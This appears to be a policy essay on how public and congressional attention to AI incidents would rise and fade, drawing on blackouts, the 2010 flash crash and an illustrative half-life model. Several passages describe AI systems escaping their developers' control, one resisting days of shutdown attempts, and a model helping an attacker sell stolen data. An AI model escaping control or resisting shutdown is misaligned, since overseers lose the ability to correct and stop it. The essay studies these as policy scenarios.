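New rules would take longer than the attention lasted. After a blackout hit the northeastern United States and eastern Canada in August 2003, the industry's reliability council wanted Congress to make its standards compulsory. FMLink's *NERC highlights progress one year after August 14 blackout* (2004) quotes the council's president complaining a year later that Congress had still not done so. Congress acted in 2005, although a proposal had been ready from the start. International agreements might come sooner if they were as modest as the first conventions after Chernobyl. Countries would agree more easily to report incidents to their neighbours than to limit what AI companies may build.

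Suppose people and companies lose a great deal of money and experts cannot agree whether an AI system was responsible. Whitehead told the Dublin panel that people could reach a point where they "no longer feel in control of their money". Alarm can spread very fast, as it did when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed within 48 hours in 2023. But Whitehead expected the public to lose trust in banks and governments more than in AI. Bank regulators and finance committees would then respond, just as vehicle regulators dealt with the Tempe crash.

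The flash crash of May 6, 2010, is a useful precedent because automated trading was involved. American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in one afternoon. The regulators' report that autumn focused on one large automated sale, but five years later prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash. By then, few people outside finance were still following the story. An AI accident could be just as hard to explain. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organizations in which the attacker allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal customers' data and asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell it. When one attacker uses several companies' models, each company can blame the others.

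A financial crisis could still lead to quick action. A Democratic aide reminded Curi that the parties had cooperated during COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis. But the quickest agreements in both emergencies were mostly to spend money on rescue and relief. Congress would probably act to protect people's savings before it argued about AI.

The final case is a system that escapes its developer's control, is found and shut down, and injures nobody. This has more or less happened already, so the next escape would be less surprising. Members of Congress and specialists would take it seriously, but most of the public would probably pay less attention than in July 2026. Attention could rise higher if the escape revealed something new, for example if the developer tried and failed for several days to stop the system.

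If an AI system escaped its developer's control without doing harm, the debate would be about control from the first day, because there would be no grid to repair and no depositors to compensate. Such an escape could therefore do more than a blackout to make people think about the danger that worries AI safety campaigners, although far fewer people would notice it. The developer would probably call it a testing failure that engineers had already fixed. If the developer said nothing, the closest precedent would be the little-noticed stuck valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

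### One disaster or several smaller incidents

An illustrative calculation shows why repeated incidents may hold attention better than one disaster. Suppose that attention to AI risk normally stands at 5 on some scale, and that an incident adds 100. Suppose also that the extra attention halves every 14 days. After *t* days, attention is then

5 + 100 × (½)^(*t*/14).

With a half-life of two weeks, the extra 100 falls to 6.25 after eight weeks, and total attention falls to about 11. If an equal incident happens every 28 days instead, a quarter of the extra attention remains when the next one adds another 100. Over repeated incidents, the extra attention settles into a cycle, falling from about 133 just after one incident to about 33 just before the next, which brings it back to 133. Adding the usual 5, total attention ranges from about 38 to 138.

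| Day | One incident | An incident every 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 105 | 105 |
| **28** | 30 | Rises from 30 to 130 |
| **56** | 11 | Rises from 36 to 136 |
| **84** | 7 | Rises from 38 to 138 |
| **Long run** | 5 | Moves between 38 and 138 |

A single disaster that added 400 would add as much attention in total as four of these incidents. But attention would fall below 38 after about seven weeks and keep falling, whereas repeated incidents would keep it at 38 or above once they had settled into their pattern. Legislatures are slow, and a bill that takes a year to pass has a better chance if its sponsors can point to a recent incident whenever it comes up for debate. The tanker spills that followed the Exxon Valdez helped the Oil Pollution Act in this way.

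The timing of disclosures matters for the same reason. If a company published four incident reports on one day, the pattern of attention would look more like that of the single disaster. If the company published one a month, each report would give its critics a new occasion to speak.

Repeated events may draw more attention than the sum of what each would draw alone, because each one can remind people of the others. *Memory Remains* (García-Gavilanes, Mollgaard and colleagues, 2016) found that articles about new aircraft crashes received 6.3 million visits in their first week, while articles about older crashes received an estimated 9.8 million more than usual. When a Germanwings pilot crashed an airliner in the Alps in 2015, for example, people also read about an American Airlines crash of 2001. Links between the articles account for part of this, but even without the linked pairs, the older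 crashes gained about as many visits as the new ones received. In the autumn of 2026, people similarly took an interest in AI incidents from May and June that they had missed at the time.

But the calculation depends heavily on the half-life. If extra attention halved every two days, as in the study by Igarashi and colleagues, almost none would be left after 28 days and the incidents would not build on one another. Nobody has measured the half-life of attention to AI as a whole subject, but two weeks may still be a fair guess, because one incident can lead to hearings, lawsuits and further disclosures, which draw attention that a count of visits to one article would not include.

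Fatigue could also invalidate the result. The calculation assumes each incident adds as much attention as the first, but monthly incidents would soon stop being unusual. If each incident added only 70% as much attention as the one before, the second peak would be about 100, the fourth 57 and the sixth 31. Within five months, a new incident would add less than a fifth as much attention as the first. The hurricane study that found less public interest in recent storms suggests this can happen even with destructive events.

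A series of AI incidents would hold attention best if the incidents differed from one another or grew steadily worse. People would probably lose interest after five similar cases of an AI escaping its test environment. An escape followed by a blackout and then a bank failure might keep their attention, if they saw all three as examples of the same problem. Campaigners would have to make that connection for them, and they mostly failed to do so with the Tempe crash, the Dutch benefits scandal and the chatbot deaths.

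### What would prove these predictions wrong

The claim that attention fades quickly is the easiest to test. After a single accident with no important new disclosures, researchers could count news stories and searches each week. If either count was still above half its peak after two months, attention to AI accidents would be lasting far longer than the studies of crashes and earthquakes suggest.

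The blackout prediction would be wrong if people spent the first month arguing mainly about control over AI while investigators still did not know the cause. That would mean fear of AI had become strong enough to shape the early debate, as energy politics did in Spain. If a major government adopted binding limits on AI within a year of a financial loss whose cause was still disputed, attribution would matter much less than nuclear power and the Dutch scandal suggest.

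Researchers could test for fatigue by comparing the responses to similar escapes. If the fifth harmless escape in a year drew as much coverage and as many hearings as the first, people would not be getting used to them. Researchers would first have to allow for the effect of press interest on incident counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a possible method. It adjusts incident counts for how widely people use a type of system and for reporting delays, and uses Google search data to help separate a real change in risk from a burst of attention.

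If a legislature passed rules within six months of an accident, and nobody had proposed those rules before it, that would weaken the view that ready-made proposals win. Congress could also pass a strict law after a disaster even if both coalitions had prepared for a political fight beforehand, which would be surprising. The Three Mile Island accident gives little reason to expect such a law, but it is one case from a different industry.

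Many AI industry insiders told Curi in October 2026 that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. If October 2027 passes without one, they will have been wrong about the timing, but that won't show how the public and Congress would react to one.
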